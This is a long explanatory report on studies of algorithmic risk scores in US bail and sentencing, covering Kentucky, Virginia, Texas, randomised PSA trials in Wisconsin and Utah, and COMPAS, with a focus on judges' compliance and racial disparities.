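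House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, made it compulsory to discuss the risk level during the phone call, which had previously been optional. The law also recommended lenient bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges had to give a reason for overriding this recommendation, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

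The cut-off at 14 was a political choice. About 90% of cases fell below it, yet judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

### A rise in lenient bail that faded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. The paper uses an interrupted time series, which measures how far an outcome departs from its earlier trend once a policy begins. Release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, according to The Intercept (2020), and by more for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share of defendants released before trial rose much less, since those who would have paid bail get out either way.

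By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Kentucky had also replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013, so the decline spans two tools, and judges losing interest in the first cannot fully explain it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia, where the influence of risk scores also faded, and concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

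A before-and-after comparison can't easily isolate the tool's effect, because House Bill 463, at about 150 pages, made many other changes. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. With fewer minor cases reaching the jails, the remaining defendants would have faced more serious charges on average, which could hide part of any rise in leniency.

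The racial gap widened after the reform because judges who saw mostly white defendants became more lenient than other judges did. When Stevenson allowed each circuit court to have its own trend, the change in racial disparities disappeared.

### How a gap can grow without unequal treatment

Suppose a state has 1,000 Black defendants, most of them in cities, and 5,000 white defendants, most of them in rural areas. Every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Before a reform, all judges grant lenient bail to 30% of defendants. After the reform, rural judges change their decisions a lot and city judges only a little.

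| | Black defendants | White defendants | Lenient bail before | Lenient bail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City courts | 800 | 1,000 | 30% | 35% |
| Rural courts | 200 | 4,000 | 30% | 50% |

Statewide, the rate rises to 38% for Black defendants (0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50%) and to 47% for white defendants (0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 50%). The two rates were equal before and are now 9 points apart, although both groups are better off and no judge has discriminated.

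An analysis that gave each region its own trend would find no racial effect here, because judges treat the races alike within each court. But the reform still caused the entire statewide gap (9/9, or 100%), since there would have been no gap under the old system.

Stevenson's regional adjustment therefore does not rule out the law as a cause of the wider gap. It would do so only if city and rural courts were already diverging for some other reason, such as crowding in rural jails. A study that compares cases the recommendation covered with cases it did not can help rule out that explanation.

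### Two cases one point apart

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, made that comparison in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). The study used about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. It excluded offences for which the law had required police to stop making arrests.

Low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not high-risk defendants, received a new recommendation in June 2011. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for them than for high-risk defendants, which is about half the starting rate of 31%. The rates had not been diverging before the law, though there were less than three months of data to check this.

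To get closer to the effect of the recommendation alone, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the score cut-offs. After the law, judges received a recommendation of lenient bail for defendants who scored 13 but not for those who scored 14. Defendants who scored 14 also had a "high" label instead of a "moderate" one, and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so subtracting the earlier gap in lenient bail rates at the cut-off from the later one should remove their effect.

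| Cut-off | Jump in lenient bail before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Defendants on both sides of the lower cut-off received the same recommendation, so the jump there should have grown only if some judges had not been hearing the risk levels before the law required it. The ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 suggests that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases.

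The other 20% matter because, for those judges, the law introduced the label as well as the recommendation. If *L* is the effect of being labelled moderate instead of high risk, the recommendation's own effect is

6.2 − 0.2*L* percentage points.

The old jump of 6.5 points is 80% of *L* plus the effect of the extra felony convictions, which presumably did not make judges more lenient. *L* is therefore at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, and the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in these marginal cases.

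That range accounts for uncertainty about who heard the labels, but not for chance variation in a short period with few high-risk cases. The 80% figure is itself an estimate, based on a 2.0-point difference that is not statistically significant.

A separate test looks at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of 0, who were obviously low risk even without a label. The share of them given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The recommendation therefore seems to have changed decisions even where the score gave judges no new information.

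### Sharing the blame for a mistake

Judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation should have had little effect on them if it mattered only as information. Albright's explanation is that it changed the consequences they faced for a mistake. Judges can expect public criticism if someone they release then commits a crime, but they can't be shown to have been wrong to jail someone who would have behaved well, because nobody sees what that person would have done.

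In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected downside of lenient bail with that of money bail. For lenient bail, this is the probability of misconduct (a missed court date or new arrest) multiplied by the blame for it. For money bail, it is the probability that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the downside to the judge of jailing someone.

Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge counts jailing the defendant as a loss of 2 units. The expected loss from money bail is then 1. The defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, for which the judge would suffer 10 units of blame, so lenient bail has an expected loss of 2 and the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If something goes wrong, the judge can point to the law, so the blame falls to 4 units. The expected loss from lenient bail is now 0.8, and the judge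 grants it. The defendant's predicted risk is still 20%, but the highest risk the judge will accept has risen from 10% to 25%.

Recommendations can also make it riskier to disagree with them. Albright points to Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man who had received low bail killed six people. Critics said, in part, that the bail did not fit his risk assessment.

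The Kentucky results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Judges may have felt bound to follow a new law, or found it easier to accept the recommendation than to give a reason for refusing it. Neither explanation depends on blame, and both would make lenient bail more common without changing anyone's predicted risk. The experiment is stronger evidence that recommendations have an effect of their own than it is for any one explanation of that effect.

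### Black and white defendants with the same score

The racial results come from the 2024 version of Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, and the 2025 version does not include the analysis by race. The estimated effect in marginal cases also changed, from almost 50% in the 2024 version to 30 to 40% in the 2025 version.

Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates, about 30% and 31%. The recommendation raised the rate by 9.4 points for Black defendants and 17.5 points for white defendants, creating a gap of about 10 points. No similar change occurred among high-risk defendants, whom the recommendation did not cover. This is evidence against the idea that city and rural courts were diverging for other reasons, unless the divergence affected only lower-risk cases.

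The gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with the same score. Statewide, judges overrode the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. Before the law took effect, Black defendants at some scores had been slightly more likely than white defendants to get lenient bail.

In a model that combined all the cases, the recommendation's effect was 8.0 points smaller for Black defendants, with a 95% range from about 1 to 15 points. If the reform caused that difference, it accounts for about 80% of the 10-point gap, though the range allows anything from a tenth to all of it. This is evidence against the deflationary claim, at least for the decision to require money bail. But the comparison is with a court that had the same score and no recommendation, so the result doesn't measure how much the score itself adds. It also doesn't measure jail time, since some people with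 money bail pay it.

Most of the difference seems to have come from judges in different places responding differently to the law, as in the example of city and rural courts. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded, the 8.0-point difference shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Individual judges may still have treated defendants unequally, because the 95% range around the 1.7-point estimate includes a difference of more than 8 points.

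Such differences between judges matter because the share of defendants who are Black varies widely across Kentucky. It is below 5% in over half of the state's 120 counties and above 30% in a handful. Among 114 judges with enough cases to compare, those with a 10-percentage-point higher share of Black defendants increased their use of lenient bail by about 4 points less.

Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in racially mixed places, where the public may be quicker to attack leniency, but the data can't confirm this. The pattern remained when the analysis controlled for the judge's race, sex, experience and last election. It weakened and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included the county's population and whether it was rural. Judges in larger counties may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race.

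It is also unclear how long the racial gap lasted. Albright's data end in June 2013, and Stevenson found that much of the rise in lenient bail had disappeared by 2016. If all judges returned to their earlier practices at the same rate, the gap would have shrunk along with the benefits.

### The cut-off and the overrides

Black defendants in Kentucky had higher risk scores on average (6.4 compared with 5.3), mainly because more of them had missed court dates or been convicted of felonies or violent crimes. How much this difference affects the racial gap in bail depends on where the state sets the score cutoff.

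If every judge had followed the recommendation and required money only from high-risk defendants, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If the legislature had instead recommended lenient bail only for low-risk defendants, the gap under full compliance would have been 10 points, because white defendants were 10 points more likely to be classified as low-risk. Moving the cut-off from 14 to 6 roughly triples the gap without changing any scores, because a larger share of Black than white defendants have scores in between. Kentucky never tried the lower cut-off, and real judges would not have followed it perfectly.

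Judges did not always follow the actual recommendation either. Across all risk levels, the gap after the reform was 9.3 points, 6 points more than if they had always followed it. A new checklist that gave Black and white defendants the same spread of scores could have removed the 3.3 points due to the cut-off, but judges could still have overridden the recommendation more often in the places where most Black defendants lived. Getting those judges to follow it would have narrowed the gap without changing any scores. Repealing the recommendation would probably have narrowed the gap too, mostly by requiring more white defendants to pay for their release.

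## Virginia sentencing and Texas bail: scores whose influence faded

As in Kentucky, risk scores in Virginia and Texas changed judges' decisions at first, but their effect faded, which limits how much of a later racial gap they can explain. Virginia's sentencing records cover fifteen years of a risk score's use, long enough to see its influence decline. A Texas county introduced a bail score on a single day, which makes its first effects unusually easy to measure.

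### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a risk score to identify them. The score came into use statewide on 1 July 2002.

The score covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts a new felony conviction within three years, using the person's record, age, sex and type of offence and, until 2013, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more previous terms of incarceration. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the judge saw a ticked box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This meant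 probation or, for people facing prison, possibly a shorter jail term, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared people just above and just below the cut-off during the score's first two years. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation clearly affected sentencing at first, although part of the effect came through prosecutors, who also saw the score and negotiated many of the sentences.

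A jump at the cut-off doesn't show whether judges became more lenient below it or harsher above it. To find the net effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible cases with other felonies before and after July 2002. The table gives the later estimates from their *Online Appendix* (2023), based on about 64,700 cases over four years.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
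| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | −0.4% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

Virginia's sentencing risk score was meant to reduce the number of people in prison, but incarceration stayed about the same. Sentences fell by roughly 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by 10% for the highest fifth, so judges seem to have treated the lack of a diversion recommendation as a reason for a harsher sentence. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that 34% of eligible offenders were diverted before the score was introduced and 33% after.

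Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which found much less jail time for people with low scores. Both findings can be true, because low scorers can get less jail time while everyone else gets more.

Moving incarceration from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced reoffending, but there was no detectable reduction. One reason may be that the score was a weak predictor, with an area under the curve of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model that used more information, including race, and its area under the curve was only 0.59.

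### Mercy for the young

Another reason is that judges resisted the score's most important input, age. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, whether they scored above or below the cut-off.

Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges were misjudging the risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as impulsive, less to blame and likely to grow out of crime, whereas youth only raises the risk score. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people than towards others with the same scores, which fits a preference for mercy better than mistakes about who reoffends.

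Relative to older defendants, young defendants still saw their chance of incarceration rise by about 4 percentage points and their sentences grow by about 13% after the score was introduced.

### Race and the score

Black defendants also had higher scores. Among people for whom the guidelines recommended the same prison sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk. Previous incarceration contributed most to the racial difference in scores, followed by employment, sex and marital status.

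Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable change in the statewide racial gap. Using six years of data, they estimated that the score lowered Black defendants' chance of incarceration by 0.2 percentage points relative to white defendants', with a 95% range from a 3.0-point decrease to a 2.6-point increase.

The estimates for sentence length allow for a larger effect. Before the score was introduced, eligible Black defendants received 10.6 months on average, counting sentences above seven years as seven. The published averages imply about 7.4 months for white defendants, a gap of roughly three months. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score added 0.6 months to the gap, which would make the tool's share about 15%. The range for that share is −7% to 30%, so the result is compatible with the deflationary claim but doesn't establish it.

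Judges' departures from the score differed by race. Black defendants received sentences about 15% longer than those of white defendants with the same score and guideline recommendation. Comparing defendants before the same judge reduced the difference to 12%. Judges might have been using race as a rough predictor of reoffending, so Stevenson and Doleac also adjusted for their own risk prediction, which included race. The difference was still about 13%.

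That 13% is a gap between people with equal scores, not the effect of the tool. Judges may have treated them just as unequally before the scores existed. If so, that helps explain why a score that favoured white defendants changed so little, since judges already favoured them.

In the 2019 version of the study, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants' after the score was introduced, in the half of courts where sentences jumped most at the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it. The way they chose these courts could also have exaggerated the increase. Some courts will have been included partly because people above the cut-off happened to receive harsh sentences after 2002. Black defendants were more often above the cut-off, so those harsh sentences would also have widened the racial gap.

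### If judges had always followed the advice

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had complied fully. The results depend on how they define compliance, because the box allowed either probation or a shorter jail term for people facing prison, and the form recommended nothing new for people above the cut-off. In the table, "uniform" means that everyone above the cut-off with the same score and guideline recommendation gets the average sentence judges gave that group.

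| Low-risk defendants | Defendants above the cut-off | Black sentences relative to white | Under-23 sentences relative to older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | Actual decisions | +4% | +13% |
| No incarceration | Actual decisions | +18% | +42% |
| 12 months in jail if facing prison, otherwise none | Actual decisions | +5% | +23% |
| No incarceration | Uniform | +6% | +74% |
| 12 months in jail if facing prison, otherwise none | Uniform | −7% | +42% |

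The percentages are rough, partly because the simulations count a sentence without incarceration as two weeks. Every rule would have hurt young defendants more than the judges' actual decisions did. For race, only the 18% increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. It occurs under the rule that makes leniency compulsory for low-risk defendants, who are more often white, and lets judges keep their discretion over everyone else. Making sentences uniform above the cut-off reduces the racial effect by about 12 percentage points under either version of leniency.

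Full compliance would also have reduced incarceration, by about 19 points if no low-risk defendant went to jail and by 7 points under the version with 12-month jail terms. The 2024 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* presents this as a trade-off between less incarceration and longer sentences for young defendants.

The simulations cover sentences but not crime. To predict crime, Stevenson and Doleac would have had to estimate how often people in prison would have reoffended if judges had released them, which they considered too speculative. Using the reoffending rate of released people with the same score could be misleading, because a judge might have imprisoned someone for a reason the score didn't include, such as a threat or a history of domestic violence.

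Even the sentencing results depend on the assumption that nobody would have changed their behaviour in response to a binding rule. Officials at the sentencing commission said that staff were less likely to fill in the risk form when prosecutor and defence had already agreed on a sentence. If the box on that form had guaranteed probation, prosecutors would have had a strong reason to avoid it through plea deals.

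### How the score lost its influence

The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years. It shrank the following year and was not statistically distinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell more slowly, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

The effect of the launch training and publicity may have worn off, or judges may have tried the score and found it uninformative. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered it. One judge told researchers that using it was like going to a psychic.

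In 2013 the commission removed employment and marital status from the score, two of the inputs that critics consider most unfair to poor and Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities changed. By then the score influenced sentences so little that almost any revision would probably have had the same result.

### Two months in Travis County

The scores' influence faded much faster in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. On 14 January 2013 the county went from scoring almost nobody to scoring about 80% of the people its jail booked. It used the pretrial tool from the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a short checklist covering age, missed court dates, previous jail terms, employment, housing stability and drug abuse. Pretrial officers often turned the score into a recommendation, which judges could reject.

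The county had not advertised the exact date, so people arrested on 12 January should have been much like people arrested on 15 January. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) therefore compares bookings shortly before and after the change, a method called regression discontinuity in time. Release on a non-financial bond, which requires no payment, rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

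These figures are percentages of the earlier rates. In Sloan and colleagues' 2018 version, the changes were about 3 to 5 percentage points for bonds and 3 points for detention. As a check, the researchers pretended that the policy had begun on each of 910 earlier dates, and about 98% of those false starts produced a smaller rise in bonds than the real one. The estimated effects were two to three times as large for poor defendants, though the difference between poor and other defendants could be due to chance. People awaiting trial showed no sign of committing more violent crime, but they may have committed slightly more nonviolent crime.

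The evidence that the effect faded is weaker than the evidence for the initial effect. Defendants booked a few days apart make a good comparison, but by March other things in the courts could have changed. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges paid closer attention just after their training and then lost interest, as in Virginia.

The 2018 version doesn't report effects by race. It uses race only as a control and to check that the people booked before and after the change were similar, so it can't show whether the brief rise in releases helped Black and white defendants equally. But if the policy stopped changing decisions in March 2013, the policy can't explain much of the racial gap among people booked that summer, whatever their scores.

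### Used or followed

A tool's effect as officials use it can be very different from its effect if they always followed it. Suppose the racial gap in detention is 10 points when judges decide alone and would be 16 points if they obeyed a tool in every case. If they follow it in a fraction *c* of cases, chosen without regard to race, the gap is

10 + 6*c* points.

When judges follow the tool half the time, it widens the gap from 10 points to 13 and accounts for 3/13, or 23%, of the total. When they follow it one time in ten, the gap is 10.6 points and the tool's share is about 6%. The tool's share shrinks as judges follow it less, but its advice is no fairer, and a law that made it binding would widen the gap to 16 points. Low use can also hide a benefit. If always following a different tool would cut the gap from 10 points to 4, following it one time in ten would cut the gap by only 0.6 points.

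The formula breaks down when compliance differs by race, as it did in Kentucky.

Officials can even move in the opposite direction from the advice. Virginia has a separate score for sex offenders, which can only raise the maximum sentence the guidelines recommend. After the state introduced it, sentences for rape fell by about 24%, according to the 2019 estimates. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score shielded judges from blame, much as Albright suggests Kentucky's recommendation did. There were too few cases to study the effect by race.

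Decisions made while a score has influence can also affect people after that influence fades. Someone sent to prison in 2003 because of an empty box would have had a prison term on record at any later arrest, and previous incarceration contributed more than any other factor to the racial difference in Virginia's scores.

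## Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

In Kentucky, Virginia and Texas, whole court systems adopted a tool at once, so researchers had to argue that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the last digit of the case number determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

### Odd and even case numbers

A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the PSA's scores, the criminal history used to calculate them and a recommendation, while in odd-numbered cases the judge received nothing from the PSA. Prosecutors could not see the upcoming numbers, so they could not steer a case into either group.

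Dane County's formula converted scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires a written promise to return to court but no payment.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed cases from the trial's first year, which began in mid-2017, and followed each defendant for 12 months. It counted only each person's first case, which left 1,891 cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a slightly updated version of the same data. The county kept randomising until the end of 2019, so both papers' results are interim. Arnold Ventures, the PSA's developer, helped fund the first analysis, though the results did not favour the tool.

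### More agreement, but no more cash bail

Judges who had seen the PSA made the decision it recommended in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% for judges who had not seen it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a 95% range of about 2 to 10, so seeing the PSA did influence judges' decisions.

It hardly changed how often they required cash, because its effects in the two kinds of case nearly cancelled out.

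| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when judges did not see it | Cash bail when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The overall difference is 0.4 points, with a range from 3.5 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The change in who has to pay could still affect one racial group more than another.

The PSA did not detectably change defendants' later behaviour either. In Imai and colleagues' data, police rearrested 28.0% of defendants in cases without the PSA and 27.3% in cases with it. For violent offences the figures were 5.2% and 6.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

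It is harder to tell whether judges made fewer mistakes, because nobody knows how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this by comparing similar groups of defendants with and without the PSA. The same share of each group would have avoided arrest if released on a signature bond, so if more of these people received one, unnecessary cash bail fell by the same amount. In the earlier data, 52.4% of defendants without the PSA received a signature bond and were not rearrested, compared with 53.1% with it. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy on any outcome.

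### Results by race

The published counts allow a comparison by race and sex, though they combine Black defendants with all others who are not white.

| Group | Cases | Cash bail without the PSA | With the PSA | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 734 | 28.7% | 29.9% | +1.2 (−5.4 to +7.8) |
| White men | 757 | 24.1% | 26.6% | +2.4 (−3.7 to +8.6) |
| Non-white women | 154 | 21.0% | 8.2% | −12.8 (−23.6 to −1.9) |
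| White women | 246 | 20.9% | 20.6% | −0.3 (−10.4 to +9.9) |

Among men in the Wisconsin data, the racial gap was 4.5 points without the PSA and 3.3 points with it. The change of −1.2 points has a range of about −10 to +8, which excludes only a very large widening. In Kentucky, the recommendation's estimated effect on lenient bail was 8.0 points smaller for Black defendants. An effect of that size would be right at the edge of the Wisconsin range.

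The PSA's share of the gap among men is −38%, but this figure means little because a gap of 3.3 points in a sample this small could be due to chance. If the PSA had added 8 points to a gap of 4.5, it would account for 64% of the resulting gap. The trial is therefore compatible with the deflationary claim but gives it little support.

The large fall for non-white women is based on 17 cash bail decisions without the PSA and six with it. With four groups to compare, chance would produce at least one result that extreme about one time in ten. Imai and colleagues did not analyse women by race because there were so few of them.

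### Comparing defendants who would behave alike

A raw gap in cash bail does not show whether judges treat similar defendants differently. Imai and colleagues therefore compared decisions within principal strata, which are groups defined by how people would behave under each decision the judge could make. "Safe" defendants would not be arrested again whatever the judge decided, "preventable" ones would be arrested again only if released on easy terms, and "risky" ones would be arrested again regardless. Applying the same groups to missed court dates, Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of defendants were safe, 13% preventable with some amount of bail, and 20% risky.

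Suppose judges require cash bail from 20% of safe defendants and 40% of everyone else, whatever their race. If 60% of non-white defendants and 75% of white defendants are safe, judges will require cash bail from 28% of non-white defendants and 25% of white defendants. The overall gap is 3 percentage points, but there is no racial gap among safe defendants or among the rest, so the judges meet the standard that Imai and colleagues call principal fairness.

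Among men, the PSA made no statistically significant difference to the racial gap within any stratum. It seemed to widen the gap between men and women, mainly by making judges more lenient towards women.

Nobody can observe which stratum a defendant belongs to, because each person experiences only one decision. Imai and colleagues estimated the strata by assuming that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, judges' decisions were unrelated to how those defendants would behave. This assumption is doubtful, since lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, which the data do not include. The results for men changed little when they allowed for some such unrecorded information.

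The strata also depend on policing. A man who carries drugs may count as safe if he lives in a quiet suburb and as preventable if he lives on a heavily patrolled street. Judges could treat everyone in a stratum alike and still pass on the effects of unequal policing.

### The PSA without a judge

The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges required it in about 25%. When the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher.

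The PSA alone did not set bail for any defendant in the trial, but the 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* shows how to put limits on what would have happened if it had. In 20.7% of cases without the printout, judges gave a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash, and how those defendants behaved is on record. In another 9.4%, judges required cash where the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, and how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown.

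Suppose 60% of the first group stayed out of trouble. The PSA alone would have required cash unnecessarily from those people, who make up 12.4% of all defendants. It would have spared at most 9.4% of defendants an unnecessary demand for cash, and only if everyone in the second group would have stayed out of trouble. Unnecessary cash bail would therefore have been at least 3 percentage points more common under the PSA alone.

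Using the real outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than judges did. It generally would not have differed significantly from judges in how often it released people who then missed court or were arrested. Whether that makes the judges better depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, the data favour judges if unnecessary cash bail is at least 35% as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for violence. For missed court dates, unnecessary cash bail must be at least 1.63 times as bad.

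The pattern was particularly strong for non-white defendants. For white defendants, the increase in unnecessary cash bail was not statistically significant for missed court dates or new arrests of any kind. This suggests that a law making the recommendation binding could widen the racial gap, even though showing it to judges had no detectable effect. But a significant result in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ, and the analysis does not test the difference directly.

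Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a now-outdated language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its choices too were harsher than the judges' decisions.

### Could judges carry the lessons over?

The same judges decided odd and even cases. A judge who learned from the printouts that a previous missed court date matters more than expected might apply that to every defendant. If seeing the PSA changes decisions by 6 points, and judges carry half of that change over to cases without a printout, the trial will measure an effect of only 3 points. The measured effect on racial disparities could shrink in the same way.

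Imai and colleagues tested whether judges decided differently after a hearing day on which they had seen the PSA in a larger share of cases. They found no sign of this across 274 hearing dates (p = 0.71). But their simulations showed that the test could reliably detect only a large effect, one that made the odds of a harsher decision about 2.7 times as high after a day when judges saw the PSA in every case as after a day when they saw it in none.

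The check would also miss slow learning, because judges who had absorbed the PSA's approach would use it every day, whatever they had seen the day before. A trial that randomly assigned the PSA to judges or courthouses instead of cases could avoid most of this problem, though it would need many judges or courthouses.

### A larger effect in Utah

A second trial, in four Utah counties, found a clear effect on bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first-arrest cases from it. The trial randomly assigned each defendant to a judge who saw the PSA or one who did not, and kept defendants in the same group if they were arrested again.

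Utah's judges made their first decision from a file, without a hearing or lawyers to argue either side. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they chose to look up.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA did not recommend release without payment | 36% | 35% |
| Judges refused release without payment, PSA not shown | 25% | 82% |
| Judges refused release without payment, PSA shown | 26% | 76% |
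| Agreement with the PSA, not shown | 70% | 42% |
| Agreement with the PSA, shown | 76% | 48% |

The PSA recommended release without payment about equally often in the two places. It looked harsh in Wisconsin and lenient in Utah because the judges were so different, although the defendants and the local formulas differed too.

Showing the PSA to Utah's judges raised release without payment from 18.3% to 23.6%, an increase of 5.3 points (95% range about 4 to 7). When the PSA recommended release without payment, judges who saw the recommendation granted it in only 28% of cases, compared with 20% for judges who did not see it. The published rates imply that about 17% of defendants with the PSA and 16% without it were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

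The main analysis does not report the effect by race. About 55% of the defendants were non-white, and with this many cases, a comparison by race could measure a change in the racial gap to within about 3 points either way, versus 9 points among men in Wisconsin. The software could not read some people's records from other states and left those people out, so the comparison would not cover everyone arrested.

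### Are the effects modest?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects. They found studies through targeted searches, citations and their own knowledge of the field rather than a systematic review, and acknowledge that this may have skewed the selection. For the effects of the tools, they relied heavily on earlier reviews, including a 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues. Most of the research is American.

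The Wisconsin trial fits their description. The 5-point effect in Utah is also modest compared with the 52% of decisions in which judges went against a recommendation they had seen, but it means about 500 more people released without payment for every 10,000 cases. It is unclear how long the effect would last, since the scores in Travis County quickly lost their influence.

Neither trial rules out a moderate racial effect. Both measure the effect of showing a judge the assessment printout in a court where other cases go ahead without one. They do not measure what would happen if a legislature made the recommendation binding, or if prosecutors and defence lawyers adjusted their bargaining in response to it.

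### From risk scores to triage scores

*Triage Score* also proposes changing what the tools predict. A risk score predicts only what a defendant would do if released without payment, so it can't show whether cash bail would help. A triage score would estimate the likely outcome of each decision.

Suppose two hypothetical defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released without payment. Cash bail would lower the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. A new arrest counts as a loss of 1, and the burden of cash bail as a loss of 0.1.

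| | Expected loss, release without payment | Expected loss, cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Second defendant | 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |

A risk score treats the two alike, whereas a triage score would favour cash bail only for the first. The triage score also allows for people who would be arrested again only if the judge required cash, such as someone who commits a crime after struggling to pay bail. The Wisconsin analysis assumed there were no such people.

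Imai and colleagues use the framework to test whether Utah's judges made better decisions with the PSA, not to build a working triage score. They find that the answer depends on how one weighs the harms involved. Decisions made with the PSA were more lenient, so they look better the more harmful one considers cash bail. A user can also add a penalty for regret, which could apply when a judge requires cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

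The estimates are again valid only if the researchers know everything that influenced the judges. That is more believable in Utah, where they obtained the files the judges had read, including the officers' statements.

A triage score could also change racial disparities, though the paper does not test this. If heavy patrols in a neighbourhood make its residents likely to be arrested again whatever the judge decides, a risk score would favour cash bail for them. A triage score would not, because cash bail would not prevent those arrests. But if cash bail keeps poorer defendants in jail because they cannot pay, it will prevent more of their arrests. A triage score could then recommend cash bail for them more often, unless its users gave enough weight to the harm of jailing them.

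## COMPAS in Broward County: biased scores and causal effects

In 2016, ProPublica investigated the COMPAS software using data on defendants from Broward County, Florida. Researchers have reanalysed the data many times since, mostly to decide whether the scores are fair. Only a few have studied whether the scores changed who went to jail.

### The 2016 dispute

Broward County used COMPAS to screen nearly everyone arrested there, except people charged with murder or another capital crime. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) describes a questionnaire with more than a hundred items about topics such as drug use, work, housing and friends. COMPAS combines the answers with the person's criminal record to give a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The exact formula is a trade secret.

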